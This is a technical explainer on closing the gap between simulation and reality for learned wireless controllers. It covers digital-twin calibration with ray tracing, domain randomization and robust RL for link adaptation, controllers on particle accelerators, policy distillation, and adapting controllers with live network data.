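Pairing is also difficult in radio, because the simulator needs the live run's user positions, traffic and interference as inputs, and the recorded interference may already include neighbours' responses to the controller. If the pairing is poor, the first method is still valid but gives a wide limit, and the second no longer reduces the number of live runs needed.

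The 3/n rule also applies to the first method. To cover all but 1 in 100,000 conditions, it would need about 300,000 pairs, which means as many live runs as a test without a simulator.

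## Fitting the simulator to the site

The statistical 3GPP model generates channels typical of a kind of place. An operator who wants to train a controller for one particular street or factory can instead build a digital twin, a simulator fitted to that site with data from it. The fitting is called calibration and has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters to adjust, such as how strongly each wall reflects, and the range each may take.
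2. Measure the real channel at known positions.
3. Search for the parameter values that minimize the mismatch between simulated and measured channels.
4. Validate the result at places and times that played no part in the fitting.

*How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks* (2025) describes the third step as an inverse problem. The operator sets up a few test transmitters and receivers and records the channels H. For any parameters ρ, the simulator predicts channels Ĥ(ρ), and the search looks for

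best ρ = the ρ with the smallest average mismatch between H and Ĥ(ρ)

### From a 3D map to a list of paths

Most radio twins use ray tracing, which works out the routes a signal can take through a 3D model of the site.

The model often starts from OpenStreetMap, a free map, and the software raises the map's building outlines into solid blocks. Each surface then needs a material, described mainly by its permittivity, which governs how much of the wave bounces off, and its conductivity, which governs how much energy the material absorbs. Standard tables give default values. The software sends out many rays from the transmitter, follows them through a set number of bounces, and keeps those that reach the receiver.

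It then computes how strong the signal is at the end of each route. Distance weakens it, and so does every reflection. For a wave that hits a surface head-on, if we ignore conductivity, the reflected share of the power is

((√ε − 1) / (√ε + 1))²

where ε is the relative permittivity. Concrete, with ε = 5.24, reflects 15% of the power, a loss of about 8 dB. Plasterboard, with ε = 2.73, reflects 6%, a loss of about 12 dB. Separate formulas cover diffraction, which bends some of the signal round edges, and scattering from rough surfaces.

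The output is a list of paths, each with a gain aᵢ, a delay τᵢ and the angles at which it leaves and arrives. The channel at frequency f is their sum:

H(f) = Σ aᵢ exp(−j2πfτᵢ)

The exponential determines whether the copies reinforce or cancel each other. At 3.5 GHz, lengthening one path by 4.3 centimetres, half a wavelength, turns reinforcement into cancellation. Since no city map is that accurate, a twin can at best reproduce how often deep fades occur around a spot, not their exact locations.

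### Adjusting materials by gradient descent

Sionna RT is an open-source ray tracer from the chip maker Nvidia. According to its technical report, *Sionna RT* (2025), it was the first fully differentiable ray tracer for radio, which means it can calculate how much its output would change if any parameter changed slightly. Gradient descent uses these derivatives to adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, then repeats.

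In *Learning Radio Environments by Differentiable Ray Tracing*, Hoydis, Aït Aoudia and colleagues (2023) used this method to fit materials. They traced the paths once, because the paths do not depend on the materials, and recomputed only the gains in each round. The mismatch combined errors in total power and delay spread, both measured as relative errors so that places with strong signals would not dominate the fit. On simulated data with known materials, the method recovered the right values in about 3,000 rounds, or ten minutes on one graphics card.

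They then tried it on real 3.4 GHz measurements from a hallway at the University of Stuttgart, using a 3D model with only the walls, floor and ceiling.

| Materials | Mean error in power | Mean error in delay spread |
|---|---|---|
| Default values from standard tables | 4.93 dB | 54% |
| Fitted values for each type of object | 2.16 dB | 24% |
| Neural network that sets the material at every point | 1.00 dB | 13% |

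The 4,900 test positions were chosen at random from the same hallway as the 5,000 training positions, so most probably had a training position nearby. The results show that the twin can fill in the gaps between measurements, but they are little evidence that it would work in the next corridor. Hoydis and colleagues warn that the neural version generalizes poorly to areas without measurements.

Gradient descent can also settle on a poor solution when it starts from values far from the best ones, as *Calibration of NYURay for Ray Tracing* (2024) reports for a ray tracer from New York University. *DeepRT-Cal* (2026) points out that adjusting the materials cannot restore a path that the ray tracer missed because the 3D model lacks the edge or object that creates it.

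### Errors in a city, a factory and an office

In *Site-Specific RIS Deployment in Cellular Networks via Calibrated Ray Tracing*, Beyraghi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2025) fitted the simulated building materials in a British city centre to signal power measured by phones. Before calibration, the simulated power was 5.69 dB too low on average, with a standard deviation of 5.71 dB. Afterwards, the mean error was −0.32 dB and the standard deviation 2.57 dB. These figures describe the area used for the fit. They exclude regions with extreme mismatches, typically caused by objects missing from the 3D model, although a controller would still have to serve the phones there.

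Smaller sites are not necessarily easier to fit. *Ray-Traced Augmentation for Signal Strength Based Localization* (2026) reports average errors after calibration of 5.0 dB at 2.4 GHz and 7.3 dB at 5 GHz for ten Wi-Fi access points.

The fit depends on which parameters the engineer adjusts. *SPARC* (Ying, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared four treatments of the same ray-tracing output in a factory and an office, at 6.75 and 16.95 GHz. The figures are root-mean-square errors in the power of individual paths, which are larger than errors in total power.

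| Correction | Factory | Office |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 dB | 23.12 dB |
| Fitted materials | 11.83 dB | 16.41 dB |
| One constant added to every path | 9.52 dB | 13.23 dB |
| Learned correction for each path | 4.74 dB | 5.39 dB |

Ying and colleagues also calculated how much of the error the materials could explain. Changing the permittivity by 30% alters a reflection from concrete or glass by less than 2 dB, and one from wood by at most 6.28 dB, but paths with a single bounce were off by 19.2 dB on average. They conclude that missing clutter and misplaced surfaces cause most of the error. This is plausible, but paths with three bounces were off by only 23.1 dB, and a single constant correction removed more of the error than fitting the materials did. Some of the error may therefore come from a fixed mistake unrelated to the room, such as a wrong antenna gain.

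Their learned correction is a linear formula that uses a few features of each path, including its predicted power, its number of bounces and the distance between the antennas. Fitting it to seven or eight measured links brought it within 1 dB of its full accuracy. It also worked on transmitter positions left out of the fitting, with errors of 4.99 dB in the factory and 5.85 dB in the office. When they fitted it in one building and applied it in the other, the error rose to about 9 dB.

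*On the Limitations of Ray-Tracing for Learning-Based RF Tasks in Urban Environments* (Manukyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2025) compared Sionna RT with measurements at 1,664 positions in central Rome. The antennas' height, direction and radiation pattern mattered most, and allowing more reflections made no difference. The paper also used the simulated signal strengths to locate real phones. Tuning the simulated antennas cut the average location error from 303 to 227 metres, but real reference data gave 118 metres. The simulated buildings were plain concrete blocks, mostly 10 metres high, so the finding about reflections may not apply to a more detailed model.

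### Different parameters with the same fit

A good fit does not prove that the parameters are right. Suppose an engineer models a large building at 3.5 GHz with

loss = 43.3 + 10 n log₁₀(d) + W × (number of walls)

and has to find the path-loss exponent n and the loss per wall W. She measures 75.3 dB at 10 metres through one wall and 107.3 dB at 100 metres through two.

| Position | n = 2.0, W = 12 dB | n = 2.6, W = 6 dB |
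|---|---|---|
| 10 m, one wall (measured) | 75.3 dB | 75.3 dB |
| 100 m, two walls (measured) | 107.3 dB | 107.3 dB |
| 50 m, open corridor (new) | 77.3 dB | 87.5 dB |

Both pairs fit the measurements perfectly, but in the open corridor they disagree by 10.2 dB, or seven to eight MCS levels by the rule of thumb from Ding and colleagues' campus measurements. The second measurement adds no information because it doubles both the logarithm of the distance and the number of walls. Repeating the two measurements would not distinguish the pairs, but a single measurement in the corridor would.

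*Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) calls this non-identifiability. It occurs in ray tracing too. Hoydis and colleagues note that different combinations of permittivity and conductivity can give equally strong reflections, and that the fitted material values also compensate for errors in the geometry. In the Rome twin, the best-fitting antenna height was 40 metres for most base stations and 55 metres for one, which may partly make up for buildings that are too low in the model.

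Measuring more than total power helps separate the parameters. *mmDiff* (2026) describes a survey in which the operator scans the site with a depth camera and records signal power by direction to distinguish each wall's contribution. *Digital Twin-Assisted Measurement Design and Channel Statistics Prediction* (2026) instead treats materials and object positions as random variables, which gives a range of predictions rather than one.

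### Old maps, missing objects and rare events

Calibration can hide a fault in the map. In Beyraghi and colleagues' method, if the simulated signal is too strong, the optimizer makes nearby buildings more transparent. If a row of trees were missing from the map, the simulated signal would be too strong, and the optimizer would compensate by changing the buildings. The twin would then match the signal at the measured positions, but it would let too much signal through those buildings towards other streets, and it would stay wrong when the trees lost their leaves.

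*OpenGERT* (2025) cites earlier research in which misplacing buildings by more than one metre also significantly degraded predictions. Maps don't show moving vehicles, so the twin must either simulate traffic or leave out the blockages it causes.

A twin can also miss the extremes even when its averages are right. *Site-Specific Location Calibration and Validation of Ray-Tracing Simulator NYURay* (2025) found that simulated path-loss exponents on city streets were within 0.14 of the measured ones, but the simulated signals were too narrowly spread in delay and angle. The distributions of these spreads became statistically indistinguishable from the measured ones only after the researchers removed the extreme links. A controller trained with too little delay spread rarely encounters channels that are strong at some frequencies and weak at others. The British calibration averaged measurements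 over 10-metre squares, which removes the fast fades.

### Beam selection trained in a twin

The best-tested use of radio twins is beam selection. At high frequencies, a base station concentrates its power in a narrow beam, which it picks from a fixed set called a codebook. Trying every beam takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the best one from a phone's position or a camera image.

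Jiang and Alkhateeb (2023), in *Digital Twin Based Beam Prediction*, trained a beam-prediction network entirely in a digital twin and tested it on measurements from a car with a 60 GHz transmitter. The best of 16 beams was among the network's top two choices 91.4% of the time. This fell to 84.8% when the twin used evenly spaced beams instead of the measured beam directions. The twin-trained network came close to its best performance with fewer than 20 real data points, while a network trained without the twin needed about 100. With more than 20 real points, it hardly mattered which set of beams the twin had used.

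This was an easy site, because the direct path dominated and the twin left out all reflections. *SiGMA* (Bian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that uses camera images, again with no real training data. The base station tries the network's top five of 32 beams and keeps the strongest. Training on a detailed 3D scene gave about 93% of the best beam's power, compared with 89% for a scene of untextured blocks.

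Other impressive figures come from sim-to-sim tests, which use no real measurements. The survey *Digital Twin Networks for 6G Wireless Systems* (2026) describes a network that, after training in a twin, needed only 30% of the "real" data to reach 98% of the accuracy of one trained on all of it. But the "real" environment was also simulated, and the twin differed from it only in lacking foliage and having its buildings shifted by two metres. *Digital Twin-Assisted Fast Beam Alignment for mmWave MIMO Networks* (2026) likewise tests on surrogate data. A network may need more real data on a street that differs from its twin in ways these tests left out.

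In *Energy-Driven Evaluation of Network Digital Twinning Applied to mmWave Beam Management*, Borges, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared a Sionna twin with 60 GHz radios as a robot drove round a table. They counted how many of the twin's best 16 beams, out of 64, were also among the real best 16, then repeated the count for the best 32. Agreement varied along the route and was higher for the best 32, partly because random guessing would score 25% with 16 beams and 50% with 32.

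### Hardware emulators

An emulator passes signals between real radios through a simulated channel. Colosseum, at Northeastern University in Boston, connects 128 software-defined radios this way, so engineers can run complete base-station software in a digital twin of a chosen site. Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues (2023), in *Colosseum as a Digital Twin*, built a twin of Arena, a laboratory with 64 antennas on its ceiling. Ray tracing took over 14 hours, reducing the channels to a form the hardware could use took 2.5 hours, and installing them took 19.5 hours. After that, anyone could replay the scenario on demand.

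The hardware simplifies the channel. It updates the channel every millisecond and allows only four echoes per link, whereas the standard TDL-A profile has 23. Its strongest signal is about 43 dB above the noise floor, so it can't reproduce the 50 dB fades that matter for ultra-reliable links.

Villa and colleagues report an average similarity between Colosseum and Arena of 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for SINR. These scores are correlations, which ignore constant differences, so one phone scored 0.994 even though its SINR differed by about 5 dB between the two systems. For a link-adaptation controller, 5 dB amounts to three or four MCS levels. In one of the throughput tests, the team sent each phone a fixed 5 Mb/s, so any two links that could carry at least that much looked alike.

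Emulators can also help test the ray tracer itself. Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, measured the channel at 20 positions in a small laboratory in Bochum. They then tested a working 5G link through the same emulator, first with the measured channels and then with the simulated ones. The errors in signal power and SINR were high near the furniture, where the simulation treated thin wooden cupboards and metal table legs as standard wood. They were also high at one position about 35 centimetres from the antenna, which is too close for the simulator's antenna model to be valid. The simulator also used a generic 3GPP antenna pattern instead of the real horn antennas' pattern, which may account for some of the error.

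### Channel models learned from recordings

A twin can work without a map by using a generative model, which learns the distribution of measured channels and produces new ones like them. One type, the normalizing flow, is a neural network that turns measured channels into simple random noise through reversible steps. Running it backwards turns fresh noise into new channels.

DeepSig, a company developing this technology, demonstrated it at an industry test event in autumn 2025. The company had recorded 145,992 channel measurements from 12 masts during a 65-minute drive in Arlington, Virginia, and it loaded channels from the trained model into a commercial emulator. By the company's account, a neural receiver fine-tuned on site-specific channels reached a 10% block error rate at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) 1.85 dB lower than receivers trained only on standard TDL channels. The demonstration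 showed a 5G link adapting its settings to the generated channels. It also revealed an SNR calibration mismatch that the company had yet to fix. DeepSig's account includes no comparison with a live link on the same streets. Chen and colleagues' corridor test provides some independent support for the general idea, because site-specific training beat standard channels over the air, but their channels came from ray tracing.

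Recordings include the effects of trees, vehicles and odd building shapes without anyone having to model them, but a model learned from them represents the network only as it was during the drive. If a controller changes an antenna's tilt, a ray tracer can recompute the paths, but the learned model has no data on the result. The drive is also too short to show rare failures. Even if all the measurements were independent, the 3/n rule means that an event absent from them could still occur as often as once in about 49,000 cases.

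### How much fidelity a decision needs

*Fidelity Where it Matters* (2026) argues that engineers should judge a twin by whether it preserves the behaviour relevant to the task, and spend their effort on the parts of the scene that affect that behaviour. A 5 dB error that affects all beams equally does not change beam selection, which depends only on how the beams rank. The same error makes link adaptation choose the wrong MCS until feedback corrects it, because that choice depends on the SINR itself.

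The gain from a more detailed scene can be small. In Bian and colleagues' test, going from 89% to 93% of the available power is a gain of about 0.2 dB, far less than one MCS level. However, they counted a failed prediction as zero power, so the difference could also mean that the less detailed scene left an additional 4% of camera frames without a usable beam. That would justify the more detailed scene for a vehicle safety service, but the operator can't tell from the average which case applies.

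A more detailed simulation also takes longer to run. On the older desktop processor used for the NYURay calibration, adding scattering raised the time per location from 93 milliseconds to 1.1 seconds. For a million locations, the total would rise from 26 hours to nearly 13 days. Keeping the twin up to date takes further computation. Borges and colleagues scored update schedules on energy use and prediction error together. A schedule found by automatic search scored better than updating at every step, though they tested it on only one run of the robot.

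An engineer can find out which parts of the twin are worth refining by changing them one at a time, such as the antenna directions, parked vehicles or wall materials, and checking whether the controller's choices change. The results from Rome and the beam codebooks suggest starting with the antennas, which are also among the easiest to check on site.

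## Training across many simulated conditions

Calibration narrows the range of plausible simulators but seldom leaves just one. In the earlier example of the large building, two pairs of values for the path-loss exponent and the wall loss fitted the measurements equally well but gave predictions that differed by 10 dB in the corridor. An engineer who can't take the missing measurement can train the controller in both simulators.

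Domain randomization applies this idea to many parameters at once. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new values for uncertain simulator parameters, such as signal loss, user numbers or sensor noise, and keeps them until the episode ends. *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (Awal, Hetzel and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as making the real system appear to the controller as one more sample from the same distribution. That requires the real parameters to lie inside the range the program draws from.

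### Average case and worst case

Write J(π, ρ) for the expected return of controller π in a simulator with parameters ρ. Domain randomization looks for

best π = the π with the highest *average* J(π, ρ), with ρ drawn from a chosen distribution

Robust RL is a family of methods that instead looks for

best π = the π with the highest *minimum* J(π, ρ), over all ρ in a chosen set

The two can lead to different controllers. Suppose the simulator has two settings, a quiet site and a busy one with strong interference, each with probability one half. The figures are invented throughputs in Mb/s.

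| Controller | Quiet site | Busy site | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (dense schemes) | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Cautious (sparse schemes) | 35 | 30 | 32.5 | 30 |

Domain randomization favors the controller with the best average performance across the simulated conditions, while robust reinforcement learning favors the one with the best worst-case performance. The controller with the higher average is better for streaming a film, but a vehicle service that needs 25 Mb/s everywhere can only use the one with the better worst case.

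Both answers depend on choices the engineer makes before training. If busy sites made up more than 71% of the distribution, the cautious controller would also have the better average. Robust RL needs no probabilities, but one extreme scenario can determine the result. If the scenarios included a deep basement where the bold controller gets 2 Mb/s and the cautious one gets 1 Mb/s, robust RL would switch to the bold controller because of a site where neither is useful. Anzalone mentions a compromise called conditional value at risk, which scores a controller by its average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

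A controller with memory can partly avoid this trade-off. If it can infer from the first few ACKs and NACKs which site it is at, it might get 55 Mb/s at the quiet site and 29 Mb/s at the busy one. Its average would then be higher than the bold controller's, and its worst case nearly as good as the cautious controller's. For this reason, controllers trained with domain randomization often receive a history of recent measurements as well as the latest one.

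### Robust training at Buffalo

*On the source-to-target gap of robust double deep Q-learning*, by McManus, Guan and colleagues, reported an early wireless test of robust RL in 2022. The team used a simulated copy of a laboratory at the University at Buffalo to train a controller that moves a mobile base station around the room to maximize its users' total data rate. A second simulated copy, with obstacles or users changed, stood in for the real network. The team left tests on the laboratory's actual radios to future work.

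They used the R-contamination model, which assumes that the true probabilities of the next state are

(1 − R) × simulated probabilities + R × any other probabilities

The published algorithm replaces the chosen move with a random different one in a fraction R of steps, whereas a strict worst-case method would assume the most harmful "other probabilities". The algorithm therefore trains against random disturbances, which makes it closer to domain randomization than its name suggests.

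Robust training had mixed results. When the changed copy had an obstacle in the middle of the room, the ordinary controller lost about 17% of its throughput, and the best choice of R reduced the loss to about 12%. When the team enlarged an existing obstacle and shifted it by 20 centimetres, robust training raised the lowest data rates by 25–30%, but it also raised them in the original copy, so the ordinary controller had probably trained badly. With two users at new positions, the ordinary controller reached 94.25 Mb/s, slightly more than the best robust controller's 93.5 Mb/s.

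In the last scenario, where four users moved, training with R = 0.15 gave about 1 Mb/s more than ordinary training, while R = 0.10 gave about 5 Mb/s less. Such a large difference between neighbouring values may be due to chance variation between training runs. It also makes R hard to set in advance, and McManus and colleagues conclude that choosing it well requires feedback from the target network. An operator with that feedback could instead use it to correct the simulator.

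### Ericsson's 240,000 simulated networks

Demirel and colleagues tested domain randomization on link adaptation at a much larger scale. They kept the carrier frequency at 3.5 GHz and the limit of five attempts per data block, and varied the following:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Antenna elements per cell | 4 or 64 |
| Cell radius | 166, 300, 600, 900 or 1,200 m |
| Bandwidth | 20, 40, 50, 80 or 100 MHz |
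| Transmit power | 20, 40, 50, 80 or 100 W |
| Antennas per phone | 2 or 4 |
| Most parallel data streams per phone | 2 or 4 |
| Users with full buffers | 1, 5 or 10 |
| Users with bursty traffic | 5, 10, 30, 50 or 100 |
| Speed of full-buffer users | 0.67, 10, 15 or 30 m/s |
| Speed of bursty users | 0.67, 1.5 or 3 m/s |
| Phone receiver | four types, which estimate the channel with different accuracy |
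| Chance that a user is indoors | 20%, 40% or 80% |

The training data came from 1,500 sampled combinations, each run with 160 random seeds, for a total of 240,000 scenarios. Each scenario simulated five seconds of network time. Together they covered two weeks and produced about 3 billion training samples.

To help the controller recognize which conditions it is in, its inputs include the antenna type, bandwidth and power of the serving cell and its strongest neighbours, along with recent CQI reports, ACKs, NACKs and MCS choices. The weight of an ACK or NACK shrinks to zero as it ages, and a special value replaces outdated CQI reports. The designers also removed differences of scale where they could. For example, the controller receives the amount of waiting data as the number of full-sized blocks needed to send it, which means the same thing at 20 MHz as at 100 MHz.

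For comparison, the team trained a *specialized* controller with the same network design and number of scenarios, all with full-buffer traffic. They tested this controller and the broadly trained, or *generalized*, one against OLLA with a 10% error target in five benchmarks. The table gives the generalized controller's gain over OLLA. The figures for B2 to B5 come from the study's comparison of network designs and are for a network the same size as the one in the main test.

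| Benchmark | Conditions | Throughput gain over OLLA |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | One cell, one outdoor phone 40–1,250 m away | 2–5.5% |
| B2 | Three cells, full buffers, steady interference | 8.5% with 4 antenna elements, 13.0% with 64 |
| B3 | Three cells, bursty traffic | 8.4% |
| B4 | Three cells, full buffers, users at 100–200 km/h | 19.3% |
| B5 | Nine cells, file transfers and chat | 6.4% |

The study summarizes these gains as about 10% for full-buffer traffic and about 20% for fast-moving users. The gain in B1 is small because OLLA already comes close to the link's capacity there.

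The generalized controller matched the specialized one in B2 and B4, although the specialized one had been trained on those set-ups, so the broad training did not measurably reduce performance. In B1, the specialized controller was too cautious near the base station, where it failed to detect that the channel was almost perfect.

The difference was larger under bursty traffic. The study reports "gains of approximately 4× and 2×" for the generalized controller over the specialist in B3 and B5. These are almost certainly ratios between the two controllers' gains over OLLA. If the generalized controller beat OLLA by 8.4% in B3, a fourfold ratio means the specialist beat OLLA by about 2%. If the 4× were a ratio of throughputs, the specialist's throughput would be roughly a quarter of OLLA's.

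Some of the benchmarks went beyond the training ranges. The fastest users in training moved at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), so most of the speeds in B4 were new to the controller, as was the chat traffic in B5. But every test ran in the same simulator that had supplied the training data. Demirel and colleagues call this sim-to-sim transfer, but only the settings changed, so an error in the simulator's formulas would affect both training and testing and could not be detected from the results. The study therefore supports the claim that one controller can serve many kinds of cell. Evidence about real cells has to come from other work, such as the tests of AI link adaptation that Ericsson has run with the operator Bell Canada.

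Randomizing the simulated networks also did not change the goal set by the reward. In a separate test, the team varied how heavily the reward penalizes failed blocks. With no penalty, the controller chose dense schemes and relied on retransmissions. In B4 this raised spectral efficiency to about 40% above OLLA's but lowered throughput. A penalty weight of 2 made the controller too cautious, and a weight of about 0.5 gave the highest throughput. An operator with a different goal, such as a delay limit for vehicles, would have to choose the reward again, however widely the simulated networks vary.

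### What the ranges leave out

Demirel and colleagues warn that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Their list allows more than 200,000 combinations, even if bandwidth and power always rise together and each phone's antennas determine its number of streams. They drew 1,500 of these, less than 1%. The network has to interpolate the rest, which is reasonable for a quantity like power but riskier where two parameters interact.

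Wide ranges can also produce networks that could not exist. The study's examples are a channel with no path loss and hundreds of users in a 100-metre cell. Training on these cases can teach the controller the wrong behaviour, so experts have to set limits on the ranges. Training can also be unstable, according to the study, because rewards vary greatly between scenarios. The controller may fail to converge or may forget what it learned earlier. The study suggests a curriculum that starts with easy or similar scenarios and widens the variation step by step.

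Varying a simulator's settings also cannot add an effect that the simulator lacks. If a simulator represents a neighbouring cell as steady noise, the engineer can vary the noise level between episodes, but it stays constant within each one, so the controller never trains on a neighbour that switches on and off between slots. Ericsson's training data may have a similar gap. The team fitted its bursty traffic to field data, but packets always arrive by a Poisson process, which proved much too smooth in Koktas and Rost's Wi-Fi test.

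Adding independent random noise in every time slot does not prepare a controller for persistent errors. The noise averages out over time, whereas a stuck sensor or a wrong antenna pattern biases every decision in the same direction. Engineers should vary persistent errors between training episodes and hold them constant within each one.

### Controllers that worked on particle accelerators

Particle accelerators provide direct evidence that controllers trained in simulation can work on a real machine. These controllers adjust magnets and electric fields to shape a beam. Training them on the accelerator itself is usually impractical. *Cheetah* (2024), which presents a fast beam simulator, estimates that training one controller on ARES, an accelerator in Hamburg, would take about three years of continuous beam time because each trial takes 10 to 20 seconds.

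The ARES controller trained in simulation instead. According to Anzalone, the training program drew a new incoming beam and new magnet misalignments for every episode, since operators can't measure either. With no further training, the controller brought the real beam closer to its target than other optimization algorithms did. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) compared it with Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the machine while tuning it. By Anzalone's account, the trained controller's typical final error in simulation was about a tenth of that of Bayesian optimization. Its advantage was smaller on the real machine, but it still outperformed Bayesian optimization in most of the 22 live trials.

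Awal and colleagues controlled 11 magnets at COSY, an accelerator in Jülich, Germany. The beam entering this part of the accelerator changes as the magnetic field of an earlier stage drifts, and operators treat it as unknown. In simulation, the team randomized the beam's shape, angle and position, the strength of the magnets and the errors in reading their settings, and added new sensor noise at every step. The controller also received its last seven observations, from which it could infer the conditions.

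In live runs, the controller's average error was 0.19 millimetres for the centre of the beam and 0.7 millimetres for its width, with target widths of 2 to 5 millimetres. No beam was lost on the way. On a simpler set of tasks that involved only the beam's position, the controller was about as accurate as a human operator and took 17 minutes, while the operator took about an hour.

The longest operating record comes from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (Wulff and Lasheen, 2026) describes a system that splits each bunch of protons into three equal ones by adjusting two phases and a voltage. Wulff and Lasheen simulated about 60,000 combinations of settings, then added noise at the level measured on the machine and random timing shifts of up to 6 nanoseconds. Operators have used the system on request since 2023, and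 since March 2025 it has also been able to run on its own. In three months of logged operation, it usually restored a degraded beam in fewer than ten steps.

The system did not work reliably on the machine at first. It uses a neural network to estimate the phase errors from a picture of the whole splitting process. In simulation the network's average error was below 0.1 degrees, but on the machine it was off by up to a few degrees. The two RL controllers reached their targets in all 50 simulated tests, but on the machine they worked only when they started near good settings. The system became reliable when the engineers used the neural network to make a rough correction and the RL controllers to refine it. They later retrained the voltage controller without bunch length as an input, because they suspected that the simulated lengths did not match the measured ones at some beam intensities.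 The models never trained on data from the machine, but the engineers used what they learned from it to change the design.

CERN's simulation also left out the known disturbance that the beam causes in the accelerating fields. Wulff and Lasheen reasoned that, on average, this acts like an error in the phase, which the training data already covered. A missing effect is therefore less harmful if it resembles something the simulator does vary, and an engineer can check each omission for such a resemblance. Rain that weakens every signal by 2 dB affects a link-adaptation controller much like a slightly larger cell would, but interference from a neighbour that switches on and off doesn't resemble any constant noise level.

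Accelerators are a favourable case because the physics of the beam is well understood, and much of the uncertainty lies in a few parameters that stay nearly constant while the controller works. The controller can also measure the beam after each step and correct its mistakes. A base station, by contrast, gets one bit of feedback per block, and the channel may have changed by then. Drift can still cause trouble at an accelerator. Anzalone describes controllers for another CERN beamline that needed only a handful of steps at first. When researchers tested them again weeks or months after training, the controllers needed more steps or failed, because the same settings no longer produced the same beam.

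### Copying a large network into a small one

A controller that works under many conditions tends to need a large network. The one in Demirel and colleagues' main test has about 340,000 parameters. Soldati and colleagues report that even a network with about 115,000 parameters takes longer to run than a commercial base station allows for link adaptation.

Policy distillation gets round this by training a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks*, did this in four steps:

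1. Train a teacher of about 105,000 parameters by RL in 5,000 randomized simulations.
2. Run the finished teacher in 1,000 more randomized simulations. For each of about 20 million states, record the 28 scores that it gives to the possible schemes. Each score qᵢ estimates the return from choosing scheme i.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(qⱼ/τ).
4. Adjust the student until its own probabilities sᵢ are close to the teacher's, by minimizing Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/sᵢ), which is zero when they are equal.

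The temperature τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the best scheme. If three schemes score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, a temperature of 1 gives them 44%, 40% and 16%. At 0.1 they get 73%, 27% and almost nothing, so training focuses on the student's choice between the two good schemes.

The table shows throughput relative to the teacher on three benchmarks. The last row is for an ordinary RL controller the same size as the smallest student.

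| Network | Three cells, 4 antenna elements | Three cells, 64 antenna elements | One cell, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 15,000 parameters | +0.04% | −0.02% | −0.21% |
| Student, 5,000 parameters | +0.14% | +0.15% | +0.02% |
| Student, 3,500 parameters | −0.17% | +0.09% | −0.54% |
| Trained directly, 3,500 parameters | about −12% | about −10% | about −25% |

A network with 3,500 parameters can evidently represent a good link-adaptation rule, but RL failed to find one at that size. The network trained directly with RL settled on a few schemes and rarely chose any above number 19. Imitation is easier because each recorded state gives the student a target for all 28 schemes, whereas each RL trial reveals the outcome of only one.

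The students' block error rates differed from the teacher's by up to 7% in relative terms, so a rate of 10% could become 10.7%. This difference hardly matters for average throughput. But if a link must fail no more than once in 100,000 packets, an engineer would have to test the student separately, because training by imitation gives little weight to states that are rare in the recordings. A student also copies the teacher's mistakes, including any that come from the simulator. Khosravi and colleagues tested their students only in simulation.

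They also merged three teachers, each trained for one type of network, into a single student. The smallest such student had 2.2–2.8% lower throughput than its teachers, a somewhat worse result than copying one broadly trained teacher. However, each specialized teacher can come from a different source, such as a drive test, a laboratory or a private network, and no single training run has to cover everything.

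Distillation after training doesn't help if the controller will keep learning on a live network, because the large teacher is too slow to make decisions there. Soldati and colleagues propose distilling throughout training instead. Small students choose the schemes at the base stations and send back the results, a central teacher learns from data from all the sites, and the training system regularly distills the improved teacher into new students.

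## Adapting the controller with data from the live system

Randomized training prepares a controller for the conditions that its engineers thought to vary. Records from the live system contain evidence about the conditions they missed, and engineers can use that evidence in several ways:

| Method | Use of live data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Continue training the simulator-trained network on it | The network loses what it learned about settings that the live data lack |
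| Learned correction | Fit the simulator's error and add the correction to its output | The correction is a guess where records are thin |
| Grounded action transformation | Alter actions inside the simulator so that they have their live effects | As above, and sometimes no simulated action has the live effect |
| Meta-learning | Adapt with a few live samples, after training for this in many simulators | The live system is unlike all of the simulators |
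| Offline RL | Train the controller on records alone | The controller overrates untried actions, or barely improves on the old rule |
| Continued learning | Keep updating the controller in service | Faulty sensors or an unusual week spoil a working controller |

### Why records of normal operation mislead

Operators rarely change their network settings, and then only slightly, while load, interference and users' movements change all the time. *From Digital Twin to Live Network*, a Samsung study by Song, Nam and colleagues, explains that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of a setting.

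A standard formula shows how much data the problem costs. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to estimate how transmit power affects throughput, with traffic load as a second input. The uncertainty of the estimated effect is

standard error = σ / (s × √(n × (1 − R²)))

Here σ is the scatter in throughput that neither input explains, s is the standard deviation of the power setting, n is the number of independent records, and R² is the share of the setting's variation that load explains. If s is 0.5 dB instead of 3 dB, the engineer needs 36 times as many records for the same precision. If an automatic rule also ties the power to the load, so that R² is 0.95, the number rises by a further factor of 20, to 720 times the original. If the rule follows the load exactly, R² is 1 and no number of records can separate the two effects.

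*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes a project by Google, DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane. The team trained a neural network to predict a cooling plant's energy use from sensor readings and control settings. The plant's old rule-based controller had left many settings unchanged throughout the recorded data, so the network learned to predict energy use without using the settings at all, and its prediction error was still low.

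The team found the fault by testing the model against engineering knowledge. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting and compared the predicted change in energy use with what they expected. For example, at a cooling load of 200 tons, two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The average score on a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for releasing a new model. Cutting the sensor inputs from 176 to 50 made the network use the settings, although its ordinary prediction error sometimes rose.

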